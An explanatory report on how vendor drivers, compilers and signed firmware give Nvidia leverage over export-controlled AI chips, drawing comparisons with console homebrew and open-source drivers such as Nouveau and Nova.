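# Vendor software and driver dependence as leverage over governed AI chips

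## The software an AI chip needs, and how a vendor could use it

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is largely the multiplication of big tables of numbers, or matrices. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. A GPU needs several kinds of software to run an AI model. Firmware runs on small processors inside the chip and starts and manages it. A driver runs on the host computer and lets programs give the chip work. The GPU also needs compilers and libraries of ready-made routines. Nvidia writes most of this software for its own chips and keeps releasing new versions for years after a sale.

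That lasting tie matters to governments because they lose track of a chip soon after it is sold. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, mostly by requiring exporters to check their buyers. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one reported way around these checks. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

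A governed AI chip is one whose location, ownership or use is subject to rules that the chip, its software or its vendor helps enforce. For example, a rule might allow a chip to run only in an approved country. Customs officers can enforce that rule only at the border. With a governed chip, software on the host might report the chip's rough location, based on the travel time of messages to known servers. If the chip was in the wrong place, the vendor might stop supporting it, or the chip might stop working. Such rules are close to becoming American law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced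 AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

How much this constrains an owner who intends to break the rule depends on how much they need the vendor's software, and that need varies between software layers.

### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

Suppose a researcher writes one line of code to multiply two matrices in PyTorch, the framework much of the field uses to write its models. PyTorch is open-source software that began at Facebook and that a foundation now maintains. It checks the matrices' shapes, their number format and the device that holds them, then calls other software, a routine written for that device, to do the multiplication.

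On an Nvidia chip, the routine usually comes from cuBLAS, Nvidia's linear algebra library. cuBLAS is part of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its chips, which consists of a language, compilers, a runtime and libraries. cuBLAS contains many kernels, which are small programs that run on the chip, and selects one based on matrix size, number format and chip model. A poorly chosen kernel can run far below the chip's full speed. Nvidia does not publish cuBLAS's source code.

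Each kernel has to be compiled into machine code. Nvidia has already compiled most of the kernels in cuBLAS, but a researcher who writes a new one compiles it on the spot. Finn's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* traces a program simpler than matrix multiplication, the addition of two lists of about a million numbers, from the compiler to the silicon of an RTX 4090 gaming card. Matrix multiplication follows the same route.

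Compilation has two stages. A program called cicc, based on the open compiler project LLVM, turns the kernel into PTX, Nvidia's documented intermediate code. PTX is not specific to any one chip and assumes an unlimited supply of registers, the small storage slots in which a processor keeps the numbers it is working on. Then ptxas turns PTX into SASS, the machine code that one generation of chips executes. In Finn's program, about ten virtual registers became seven physical ones. The compiler also wrote timing information into the instructions, specifying how many cycles to pause after each and which loads from memory must finish before the next may start. The chip depends on this information because it lacks most of the circuitry that a modern central processor uses to work out such timing as it runs. Anyone who writes a substitute for ptxas must set the timing bits correctly, but Nvidia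 does not document their layout, and outsiders have reconstructed it from measurements.

An owner can keep this compiler fairly easily. Nvidia's *PTX Compiler APIs*, the manual for a library in the free CUDA Toolkit, explains that the driver contains a PTX compiler and that the toolkit supplies a separate one. With the toolkit's version, a program can compile its kernels early, store the SASS and load it later. It can also accept newer PTX than an old driver could handle, so an owner stuck with an old driver can still run newer kernels. However, the library compiles only for a fixed list of chips, so a copy saved today will not produce SASS for a generation that Nvidia has yet to release. Ordinary PTX can be compiled for later chips, but PTX written for the special features of one architecture compiles only for that architecture, and the fastest matrix instructions on Nvidia's H100 require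 PTX of this kind.

The CUDA runtime matches the function named in the program to its compiled kernel and passes the call to libcuda, the part of the driver that runs inside the user's program. Like the compiler, both the runtime and libcuda are closed source. The first time a program uses a kernel, libcuda copies the SASS into the chip's memory. It then writes a description of the job (256 bytes in Finn's trace) that gives the location of the code and its arguments and the number of threads to run. It puts a command to run the job in a queue in the host's memory and writes to a register on the chip called the doorbell. The chip fetches the command and divides the job among its processing units (128 on the RTX 4090).

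The kernel-mode driver, nvidia.ko, sits below libcuda and is part of the operating system. (Here "kernel" means the core of the operating system, not the small programs described above.) Nvidia publishes the driver's source code for its recent chips. Finn counted 948 requests from one tiny program to the driver's device files, almost all to set up memory and queues. The launch itself makes no such request, because libcuda writes directly into memory it has already mapped. The published driver could therefore refuse a program a queue or take one away, but the individual multiplications do not pass through it.

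The lowest layer of the software is GSP-RM, the firmware on Nvidia's GPU System Processor, a small processor inside the chip. The firmware initialises and manages the chip for the driver. Nvidia supplies it as a closed, cryptographically signed binary. The chip checks the signature at start-up and will not run a version that fails.

| Layer | Nvidia example | Who writes it | Public source? |
|---|---|---|---|
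| Framework | PyTorch | Open project with many corporate contributors | Yes |
| Library | cuBLAS | Nvidia | No |
| Compiler | cicc, ptxas | Nvidia | No, though cicc builds on open LLVM |
| Runtime | CUDA runtime | Nvidia | No |
| User-mode driver | libcuda | Nvidia | No |
| Kernel-mode driver | nvidia.ko | Nvidia | Yes, for recent chips |
| Firmware | GSP-RM | Nvidia | No, and signed |

"No" in the last column means that the layer is harder to read, but outsiders still manage it. Finn worked out what libcuda writes to the chip by inserting a small library between the program and the system, dumping the memory that libcuda had mapped, and decoding it using Nvidia's published header files and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He observed only one launch on one card, and writing a driver would take much more than that.

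### What a cluster adds

Large models do not fit on one chip, and training one may take tens of thousands of chips, which have to combine their results at every step. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call fast communication between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced systems. On Nvidia hardware, a library called NCCL usually handles this communication, and Nvidia publishes its source code.

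The network that connects the chips also needs software. In the common Nvidia servers that join eight GPUs through switch chips, a closed-source program called Fabric Manager must configure the switches before CUDA programs will start. Between servers, the network adapters and switches run their own firmware and drivers, and a good share of that equipment also comes from Nvidia, which bought the network firm Mellanox in 2020. An owner trying to do without Nvidia's software could ignore the network if they had only one chip to run, but would have to deal with it if they had a thousand servers.

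Operators also need to know which machines are failing. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as a free program that customers install on their servers. It sends data on use, temperature, power draw and faults to an online dashboard, and can also sort the equipment by physical location. Operators also rely on the vendor's engineers to trace obscure faults and arrange replacements. Unlike a driver, which an owner can copy to a disk, this help ends when the vendor withdraws it, and a large cluster breaks down often enough for that to matter.

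### Withholding and enforcing

A vendor can gain leverage by withholding something the owner needs, such as new drivers, security fixes, repairs, engineers' time or the next generation of chips. The software doesn't have to check compliance, as long as the vendor can find out who has broken the rule. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence currently supports this kind of leverage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, which it said covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool itself does not block anything,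 and according to Exame, Nvidia has said that the software reads data without changing how the chips run and that its GPUs contain no remote off switch.

The other kind of leverage comes from software that enforces the rule without anyone at the vendor making a decision. CNAS gives the example of offline licensing, in which a chip uses up its licence as it performs calculations and slows down or turns off when the licence runs out. The same paper proposes capping the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could run many small jobs but not train a frontier model. The exporter could update the limits. Both schemes are close to commercial practice, since CNAS notes that some chip firms already sell "operating licenses" that let the firms deactivate certain features remotely.

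Withholding software takes effect slowly, because software already delivered keeps working, and it hurts most when the owner expects to need something new. Enforcement can take effect at once, but anyone with access to the part of the stack that contains the check can try to remove it. CNAS concedes that such commercial mechanisms are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The vendor benefits from combining the two methods. If the software needs a fresh licence every month, for example, an old copy soon becomes useless.

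Many proposals start with reporting alone. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that give outsiders visibility from mechanisms that enforce rules, but they mention that one could lead to the other. A government that knew where smuggled chips had ended up could have them deactivated in countries under export control. Reporting a chip's location has no consequences for its owner until someone deactivates the chip or withholds something from the owner.

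### Four ways out, and what they cost

An owner who wants to run a chip outside the rules has four options.

The first is for the owner to save a copy of the vendor's software and keep using it after the vendor stops supplying it. For Nvidia chips, the copy must include the kernel module, libcuda and GSP-RM from the same release. Over time, the saved copy will have unpatched security holes and lack the newer libraries that new models need.

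The owner could also alter the vendor's software so that it no longer reports or checks. Where the source is public, as with nvidia.ko, a competent programmer can edit and rebuild it. Changing a closed library requires editing its binary code. Signed firmware is harder still to change, because the chip rejects an altered copy unless the owner also defeats the signature check.

Owners can also replace the vendor's software with an open-source driver, compiler and libraries, which anyone may change and build. Open projects already do some of what CUDA does. Switching takes programming time and often reduces speed, and the owner may still need the vendor's firmware.

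Finally, the owner can move the work to another maker's chip that is not subject to the rule. The owner would then have to buy hardware, port code and accept whatever performance the other chip offers.

Mixtures are possible, and common sense suggests that owners will use them. A saved copy of the firmware may sit under an altered driver and a replacement library. What counts is the cheapest arrangement that gets the work done, which leads to a simple piece of bookkeeping:

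**leverage = the cheapest of the four costs − the cost of complying**

This report introduces the formula to keep the comparison clear, and it is not a standard measure from the literature. All costs cover the same period and include lost speed, breakdowns and the risk of penalties as well as money. A purely self-interested owner complies if the result is positive and breaks the rule if it is negative.

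Complying costs some chip owners far more than others. A cloud company in an approved country may only have to install a monitoring program and answer auditors. The holder of a diverted chip, one that reached a buyer or country for which its export was not authorised, has to switch the chip off and lose the value of its work. The table gives invented figures in thousands of dollars per chip, with complying costing the approved owner 2 and the holder of the diverted chip 50.

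| Situation | Saved copy | Alter | Replace | Move | Leverage, approved owner | Leverage, diverted chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 3 | −45 |
| Vendor hardens its signatures | 5 | 300 | 80 | 60 | 3 | −45 |
| Saved copies expire | 100 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 28 | −20 |
| Both measures | 100 | 300 | 80 | 60 | 58 | 10 |

Hardening the signatures makes altering the software ten times more expensive, but on its own it doesn't increase the vendor's leverage, because an owner with a working saved copy has no reason to alter anything. Making saved copies expire does increase the leverage, but only up to the cost of altering the software, which is then the owner's cheapest alternative. With both measures in place, the holder of the diverted chip does better to switch it off, by a margin of 10, and the cost of moving to another chip limits the leverage. Spending more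 on protecting the software is then wasted unless that cost also rises.

The per-chip figures don't show that altering or replacing software is mostly a one-time cost. If a replacement stack takes $8 million of programming, it costs $80,000 per chip for an owner of a hundred chips and $800 per chip for an owner of ten thousand. If the programmers then publish their work, the next owner has only the cost of installing it and any loss of speed. Moving to other hardware doesn't get cheaper in this way, because every owner has to buy the new chips.

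## What console homebrew replaced and what it borrowed

Game consoles are the most familiar example of hardware that makers try to control after selling it. A console runs only software that carries its maker's signature, and owners have found ways around that check on most popular models. Hobbyists wrote some of their own compilers, libraries and games, but they also kept or copied a good deal of the makers' software. Pirates needed more of that software than anyone, yet they had the easier job. This matters for AI chips because few owners could rewrite CUDA, so the chips would be a much harder target if getting around a maker's controls meant doing without its software.

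"Homebrew" means programs that people write for a console without its maker's approval, such as small games, media players and emulators of older machines. A homebrew program needs some way to start, read the controller and draw on the screen, but it doesn't matter whose code does those jobs. A copied commercial game relies on the maker's operating system behaving as usual, so pirates keep that system and alter the parts that check where a game came from.

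Piracy takes far less new code than homebrew. *The future of console homebrew (and a shot of Espresso)*, an essay by a member of the console-hacking group fail0verflow from almost seven years after the release of Nintendo's Wii, explains that homebrew developers must work out how the hardware behaves and write code to support it, while a game loader needs only a few patches. The core of the first PlayStation 3 loaders was one small change to a system call. The writer also made a loader for Wii games, never released, in a couple of hundred lines on top of existing homebrew libraries. According to the essay, people who wanted homebrew were the first to break every console after the PlayStation 2, and pirates came later, apart from tricks played on disc drives. This account makes the homebrew side look good, and the writer belongs to that side, but Hackaday's *libogc Allegations Rock Wii Homebrew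 Community* (2025) also describes a loader for copied games as the usual next step after someone first runs their own program.

### The Wii: a free compiler on top of Nintendo's operating system

Nintendo's Wii, released in 2006, has two processors. The main one runs the game directly, with no operating system. A small second processor runs IOS, Nintendo's operating system (unrelated to Apple's iOS), which manages USB, networking, the SD card, the disc drive, the flash storage and security.

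Hobbyists had their own compiler for the main processor, which the volunteer project devkitPro had adapted from the open-source compiler GCC. Nearly all Wii homebrew also used libogc, a C library that Michael Wiedenbauer and Dave Murphy had begun for the Wii's predecessor, the GameCube. With these, a programmer could write and build a game without Nintendo's development kit. But when the game read a file from the SD card, libogc passed the request to IOS. According to the *IOS* page on WiiBrew, the hobbyists' reference wiki, nearly all software that uses libogc relies on a running IOS.

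Some hobbyists did write a substitute for IOS. fail0verflow's *MINI*, whose name stands for "MINI is not IOS", dates from 2008 and 2009. It does not support USB, networking or the disc drive, and it cannot write to the flash filesystem. Its developers recommended it for repairing damaged systems and for giving Linux full access to the hardware. Most homebrew kept using IOS, which was already on every console. Nintendo kept many versions of IOS side by side on each Wii, in numbered slots, and froze the programming interface of each. Hobbyists could put a patched version in an empty slot and delete it if it failed. Owners could get a saved or altered copy with little effort.

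In the spring of 2025, even libogc's independence came into doubt. Hector Martin, lead developer of the Homebrew Channel, the menu most owners use to launch Wii homebrew, closed the project. On the front page of its public code archive, fail0verflow's *hbc*, he accused libogc's developers of decompiling large parts of Nintendo's development kit and pasting in pieces of its header files. He also accused them of taking the library's threading code from RTEMS, an open-source operating system for embedded devices, and removing the credits.

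The RTEMS accusation has held up well. RTEMS Project's *RTEMS DevKitPro/LibOGC Copying Of Code Without Attribution* (2025) reports that the maintainers compared libogc with old versions of their own code and found signs of systematic copying, along with some code from Linux. Alberto Mardegan, a more recent libogc contributor, had argued in *No, libogc did not steal RTEMS code* (2025) that the earliest version of one disputed function lacked features RTEMS already had, which suggested to him that the developers had used RTEMS as a model and written their own code. He later added a note that people had sent him evidence of similarities beyond what one might call inspiration.

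Because RTEMS is open source, copying it without credit broke a licence but did not make homebrew depend on Nintendo. The claim about Nintendo's kit matters more for independence, and it remains unsettled. Hackaday reported that Murphy accepted some code may have come from reverse engineering the kit, but denied that anyone had read its source code or used tools to turn machine code back into C. He also said the project had no interest in litigating something from 21 years earlier. Both sides agreed that leaked Nintendo material existed and had played some part. The best-known independent console library therefore probably derives in part from the console maker's own work, though how much is unclear. Nintendo could have sued over the library but could not have disabled it. Martin had suspected the copying since at least 2008 but kept using the library because the whole Wii scene already depended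 on it.

Wii homebrew could use the graphics chip. In 2024 Mardegan revived a project that translates OpenGL, a common graphics interface, into GX, the Wii's own. He had a billiards game running in under a month. Newer games rely on shaders, small programs that run on the graphics chip, but the Wii's chip can't run modern ones. For the puzzle game chro.mono, he rewrote more than a dozen shaders by hand, and the game ran at 60 frames per second.

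### The PlayStation 3: Linux by Sony's permission

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 from 2006 with a menu option called "Install Other OS", and many owners used it to run Linux. The operating system, compilers and applications on those machines were all open source, but Linux ran on top of Sony's hypervisor, a layer of software that manages the hardware and controls which parts an operating system can use. Sony's *Linux Kernel Overview* (2008) explains that Linux could use the USB controllers directly but had to go through the hypervisor to read the disk or send a network packet.

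Sony kept the graphics chip closed. Uytterhoeven's *ps3*, a patch that a Sony engineer contributed to the Linux kernel, describes how Linux worked around this by drawing its picture in ordinary memory and using a hypervisor call to make the graphics chip copy it across at every screen refresh. That was enough for a desktop, but Linux programs had no graphics acceleration. According to T2 Linux's *Sony Playstation 3 and T2/Linux*, they could use most of the console's main processor, the Cell, including six of the small cores that made it fast at arithmetic.

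In 2010, after hackers had begun using Linux to study the console's protections, Sony withdrew the option to run it. According to PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware 3.21 Coming April 1st* (2010), owners could install the new firmware and lose Linux, or keep the old firmware and lose access to the PlayStation Network, online play, and any game or Blu-ray disc that required version 3.21 or later. Sony did not have to change anyone's console remotely, because withholding services and new games made the old firmware less useful and left players who cared about both with little choice but to update.

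In 2009 the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, bought 336 PlayStation 3 consoles and joined them into an experimental cluster capable of 53 trillion calculations a second. *Sony's Linux lock-out on PS3 brings three lawsuits, riles Air Force* (Brown, 2010) reports that the laboratory found this much cheaper than conventional servers and contracted for 1,700 more. Sony's update, which removed Linux, did not affect the installed machines, because the laboratory would have needed the new firmware only to play against other people online (Los Angeles Times, 2010). But consoles sent to Sony for service came back with the new firmware and without Linux, and new consoles shipped that way too. The laboratory could keep its cluster running but would struggle to replace machines as they failed.

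Of all the console cases, this one most resembles the position of a bulk buyer of AI chips. The older firmware kept working. A 200-console cluster at EPFL, a Swiss university, ran until 2015, and PS3-Linux (2024) still listed the older models as supported if they had firmware 3.15 or lower. OSNews' *Linux on the 7th generation of consoles PlayStation 3 and Gentoo* describes how hobbyists altered the newer firmware to restore the Linux option, but this came too late to help anyone planning a cluster in 2010. Owners also filed three lawsuits against Sony within about five weeks of the feature's withdrawal.

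### The Switch: Nintendo's system, altered

Hobbyists kept most of Nintendo's software on the Switch, Nintendo's 2017 console. Their main tool is Atmosphère, which its developers call "customized firmware" and which replaces or modifies several layers of Nintendo's system. According to the *Atmosphère* documentation, its loader replaces Nintendo's, then loads Nintendo's kernel and core system modules and patches them as needed. A custom secure monitor, the most privileged software on the main processor, replaces Nintendo's version. The developers later wrote their own kernel, but as switch.hacks.guide explains, Atmosphère still runs on top of Horizon, Nintendo's operating system.

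Homebrew programmers have an independent compiler, devkitA64, and an independent library, libnx. SciresM, TuxSH and colleagues credit both to devkitPro and a hobbyist documentation project in *Atmosphère*. Programs built with these tools still need the altered system to run. For example, RetroArch, a popular collection of emulators, requires Atmosphère on the Switch.

Owners who kept Horizon also kept its drivers and its ability to run commercial games, so they gave up much less than the PlayStation 3's Linux users had. Those same capabilities made the altered system valuable to pirates. Nintendo's main response has been to ban consoles from its online service when it detects tampering. Each Switch identifies itself to Nintendo's servers with its own certificate, so the ban applies to the console even if the owner opens a new account. This is a heavy penalty for someone who plays online,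 but it doesn't affect someone who runs emulators on a console that never connects.

| Console | Independent software | Maker's code kept or altered | What owners lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wii | Compiler; at least part of libogc | IOS; possibly part of libogc | Little with IOS; USB, network and disc access with MINI |
| PlayStation 3 | Linux, compilers, applications | Hypervisor and firmware | Graphics acceleration; from April 2010, online play and newer games |
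| Switch | Compiler, libnx, secure monitor, later a kernel | Most of Horizon | The online service, if Nintendo detects the changes |

Homebrew on older consoles relied less on the maker's software. For Sega's Dreamcast, hobbyists wrote KallistiOS, a development kit that also provides many of the functions of an operating system. According to the ps2dev project's history, PlayStation 2 developers wrote their own networking software and drivers for hard disks and USB devices between 2002 and 2004. Those consoles had far less system software to replace. By the time of the Wii, a complete replacement was a large job that few people wanted to do, since a patched copy of the maker's system did more.

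### A hobbyist's standards and a data centre's

The console record therefore offers little evidence that dependence on vendor software protects a machine. Switch pirates depend completely on Nintendo's operating system, and modifying it was still their easiest option. The holder of a diverted AI chip is in much the same position. They would rather keep CUDA and remove any check that blocks them than write a substitute, provided the chip's firmware signature checks allow the removal.

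A clearer difference between consoles and AI chips is how much speed the owner needs. A hobbyist has one machine and no deadline. Mardegan cheerfully describes porting games to old consoles as useless, and if a game runs too slowly, he can pick a simpler one. If a company with 10,000 AI chips uses a replacement library that runs at half speed, it gets the output of 5,000 chips while paying about as much for buildings and hardware as it would at full speed.

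The Air Force also needed speed, and it needed very little of Sony's software to get it, because the Cell did the arithmetic and Sony had opened most of the Cell to Linux. Nvidia had made the console's graphics chip, and neither company had published instructions for programming it, according to PS2Dev wiki's *RSX*, a page saved in January 2009. PSDevWiki's *PS3 GPU Driver* describes a later community driver that used the chip only to copy memory. Linux alone would have been nearly useless to the Air Force if its calculations had required the graphics chip. An AI chip is more like the graphics chip in this respect, because the vendor's driver, compiler and firmware control the part that does the arithmetic.

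The gap narrows when somebody has already written an open driver for a related chip. fail0verflow expected that adapting the existing Linux drivers for Radeon graphics to Nintendo's Wii U would be much easier than starting from scratch. Experience with Sony's PlayStation 5, which also has Radeon graphics, partly supports this. Linux now runs on consoles with firmware 6.02 or earlier, and Notebookcheck relays tests in which an emulator on that system ran graphics-heavy PlayStation 3 games well. Standby does not work, and Hackaday's *Running Linux On The PS5 With A Hypervisor Exploit* (2026) notes that Linux has no drivers for much of the other hardware, though hobbyists can put up with these limitations.

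Homebrew developers can also lose interest. fail0verflow got past nearly all of the Wii U's protections within about a month and shared the work with about thirty trusted people, but none of them built a homebrew platform. By then a $25 Raspberry Pi roughly matched the Wii at a tenth of its launch price and ran open software from the start. Owners of AI chips have no cheap substitute like this, and they can afford to hire the kind of programmers that the Wii U never attracted.

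## Signed firmware and why open drivers still load it

A patched copy of Nintendo's system runs on a Switch only because hackers found a way past the console's signature check. Nvidia's chips apply the same kind of check to their firmware, and open-source programmers have had to deal with it since 2014. They have rewritten the kernel-mode driver more than once, but on recent chips their drivers still load firmware that Nvidia wrote and signed. An owner who wants to escape a rule therefore can't count on changing the firmware, but may not need to, because an old copy from before the rule still has a valid signature.

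### From power-on to GSP-RM

Nvidia signs firmware files with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that Nvidia signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. The chip has to start from code that an attacker cannot rewrite, so the first code it runs is stored in a boot ROM, a memory whose contents are permanently set at the factory. That code checks the next program before starting it, and the checks continue this way up to GSP-RM.

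Ampere, Nvidia's 2020 generation, takes several such steps. Its chips contain small processors that Nvidia calls Falcons, including the GSP, which runs GSP-RM, and SEC2, a security engine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, firmware on a Falcon runs at one of three levels. "Heavy secure" code can reach almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature. "Light secure" code can do less, and "non-secure" code has the fewest rights. GSP-RM is light secure, and only code already running at the heavy-secure level can load it, so the driver cannot simply copy GSP-RM to the GSP and start it.

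The process begins before the driver loads. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes a heavy-secure program, FWSEC, stored in the card's ROM. After a reset, FWSEC verifies the firmware for other small processors on the chip and loads it onto them. The driver then has FWSEC reserve a region of the chip's memory for power-management data, and only heavy-secure code can access that region afterward. Next, the driver points SEC2 to a program called Booter in the host's memory. SEC2 copies Booter into its own memory, and SEC2's boot ROM checks Booter's signature. Booter then authenticates GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP.

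These levels are awkward even for a driver written with Nvidia's help. While GSP-RM is running, SEC2 needs another light-secure program, but by then nothing on the chip is free to load it. The driver has to make the GSP briefly run a heavy-secure program that loads it, then let GSP-RM resume.

This sequence fits the Ampere chips in gaming and workstation cards better than it fits GA100, the chip in Nvidia's A100 data-centre product. In *gpu*, a letter introducing new code for an open driver, Nvidia engineer Hubbard (2026) notes that GA100 starts its firmware more like Turing, the 2018 generation, than like the other Ampere chips.

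Hopper, the generation of the H100, and its successor Blackwell start more simply. Their Foundation Security Processor (FSP) boots from its own ROM as soon as the chip has power, independently of the host. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver has little to do. It waits until a register shows that the FSP has finished starting, then sends the FSP one message. The message gives the location in host memory of a program called the FMC, along with the program's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), a public key and a signature. It also gives the position and size of the protected memory region and the location of the GSP's startup settings.

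The FSP checks the signature against the key and the hash. If the check succeeds, the FSP starts the FMC, which authenticates and launches GSP-RM. Since the driver supplies both the public key and the signature, the check is useful only if the chip can also recognise the key as Nvidia's. The documentation does not explain how the chip does this.

The FSP then reports success or an error to the driver. The documentation describes no penalty for a failed check and no fallback to unsigned firmware. But the FSP starts the FMC only after a successful check, and only the FMC loads GSP-RM, so a chip that receives an altered FMC never loads GSP-RM.

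| | Ampere | Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point in the chip | Boot ROM on SEC2 | Boot ROM on the FSP |
| What it checks | Booter | FMC |
| What checks GSP-RM | Booter | FMC |
| The driver's part | Extract code from the card's ROM, run FWSEC, manage two small processors, start Booter | Wait, send one message, read the reply |

The FSP also gives access to settings that survive a restart, which Nvidia calls "knobs". They include settings for error correction, confidential computing and NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia chips. One of these knobs would be a natural place to store CNAS's proposed cap on high-speed connections. For now, the documentation presents the knobs as ordinary configuration and doesn't specify who may change which one.

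### Nouveau and the missing firmware

Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia cards that began as a volunteer project and relied mostly on reverse engineering. Its developers also wrote firmware for older cards, but they lost that option with the cards Nvidia released in September 2014. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images* reported that month that some functions of the new Maxwell cards worked only with firmware signed by Nvidia. The conference slides *nouveau*, by Red Hat engineer Airlie, date the change to the second series of Maxwell chips.

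From then on, the developers could write the host driver but had to wait for Nvidia to supply the firmware. According to *Status Report*, a 2016 Nouveau presentation, Nvidia released the first signed files for these cards in February 2016, seventeen months after the cards went on sale, and Linux could use them for accelerated graphics a month later. By the end of that year, Nvidia had still not supplied the firmware for the power-management unit, and work on power management had stalled. Most chips in the next generation, Pascal, also lacked signed graphics firmware, though Nouveau could already accelerate graphics on GP100, Pascal's data-centre chip.

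The missing power-management firmware mattered most because a card starts at a low clock speed and the driver has to raise it when there is work to do. Nouveau could not do that on the newer cards. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken*, the GTX 700 series, the last before the signature requirement, remained Nouveau's best-supported series for years, while the GTX 900 and later series stayed at their low starting speeds. The project had managed without Nvidia's firmware on earlier cards, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the difference.

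Still, this episode is less relevant to leverage over AI chips than it first seems. Anyone who wanted full speed from a GTX 900 could download Nvidia's own closed driver, which included the firmware, so the slowdown affected only people who insisted on open software. The holder of a diverted chip has no such objection and will use Nvidia's files if they can get a copy.

Nouveau's developers eventually adopted Nvidia's firmware as well. In late 2023, Linux 6.7 let the driver load GSP-RM on Turing and newer cards. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* reports that Ben Skeggs, Nouveau's longtime maintainer at Red Hat, wrote most of the code and that Airlie helped finish it after Skeggs stepped down. GSP-RM handles power management as well as start-up, so Nouveau no longer needed its own firmware to raise the clock speed. At first, the driver used GSP-RM by default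 only on the RTX 40 series, and Phoronix warned readers not to expect the performance of Nvidia's driver.

The new arrangement tied Nouveau to particular versions of Nvidia's firmware. Nvidia can change the format of the messages between the driver and GSP-RM from one release to the next, so a driver has to match the firmware release it loads. The Linux 6.7 code matched the firmware from Nvidia's 535 series, and Airlie wrote that the project would stay on that release as long as possible.

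Nvidia's own open kernel driver divides the work in much the same way. According to Nvidia's installation notes, the open version can't support chips older than Turing because it depends on the GSP, which they lack. Nvidia supports only the open version on Grace Hopper and Blackwell systems.

### Nova in 2026

Engineers from Red Hat and Nvidia are writing a successor to Nouveau, called Nova, in Rust. It is meant for chips that have a GSP, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers*. Phoronix reported in *The New Rust-Written NVIDIA "NOVA" Driver Submitted Ahead Of Linux 6.15* that the first submission had about 1,200 lines, more than 400 of which were a to-do list.

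Support for data-centre chips came late. By January 2026, Hubbard had tested the Hopper and Blackwell code on two RTX chips, one Ampere and one Blackwell. GA100 was known not to work yet, the H100's chip might work but nobody had tried it, and he had not thought about Blackwell's data-centre chips. That spring, in the seventh version of *gpu*, Hubbard still listed tests only on a GTX 1650 gaming card and two workstation cards.

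In June, Danilo Krummrich (2026) submitted code for Linux 7.2 that added support for GA100 and the FSP start-up sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, including the data-centre chips GH100 and GB100. The main new file for communicating with the FSP is only 320 lines. The code includes definitions for one release of Nvidia's firmware, 570.144, so Nova is tied to Nvidia's releases just as Nouveau is. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* reported that by August the developers were reworking the start-up code and the firmware format for the next Linux release.

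Krummrich and Hubbard presented the Nova driver project at the Linux Plumbers Conference in Prague on 5 October (*Nova*, 2026). By then Nova could start GSP-RM on chips from Turing to Blackwell and had some basic functions, according to IlSoftware.it's Italian report on the talk, *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*. Running CUDA programs was still future work. Nova also doesn't offer the interfaces of Nvidia's existing kernel driver, so software that runs on top of it will have to change. The developers want Nova to eventually replace both that driver and Nouveau. For now Nouveau is ahead on data-centre hardware because it already supports Hopper and Blackwell through GSP-RM, according to a Phoronix item that LinuxBot reposted in June as *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver*.

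The newer nvdriver project, developed outside the Linux kernel, also needs Nvidia's firmware, which users have to extract from Nvidia's own download, according to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*. Its developers wrote the driver with AI help. It replaces Nvidia's kernel module and runs existing CUDA programs unchanged. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* called it experimental in December 2026.

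Open drivers have thus replaced the host side of the kernel driver, while Nvidia's firmware has stayed and taken on more of the work. A driver is much easier to write when GSP-RM handles the difficult parts, and Nova is designed to take advantage of this. For instance, Nova can instruct the firmware to create virtual GPUs so that several virtual machines can share one GPU, according to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*. But owners can't change the tasks that move into the firmware. An owner could edit a location or licence check out of the kernel module or switch to another driver, but a check in GSP-RM would apply under Nouveau, Nova and nvdriver alike. Open compilers and runtimes wouldn't help either, because they sit higher in the stack.

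### An old copy still has a valid signature

A signature proves that Nvidia released the firmware, but not that Nvidia still wants it to run. If Nvidia added a location check to next year's GSP-RM, an owner could avoid it by keeping this year's version, without forging a signature. The chip would keep accepting that version unless something inside the chip changed. Nouveau's developers relied on this when they decided to stay on one release for as long as possible.

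Rollback protection is the usual remedy. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, and that number can go up but never down. James Petrie calls this mechanism a ratchet in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), his design for adding licences to existing chips.

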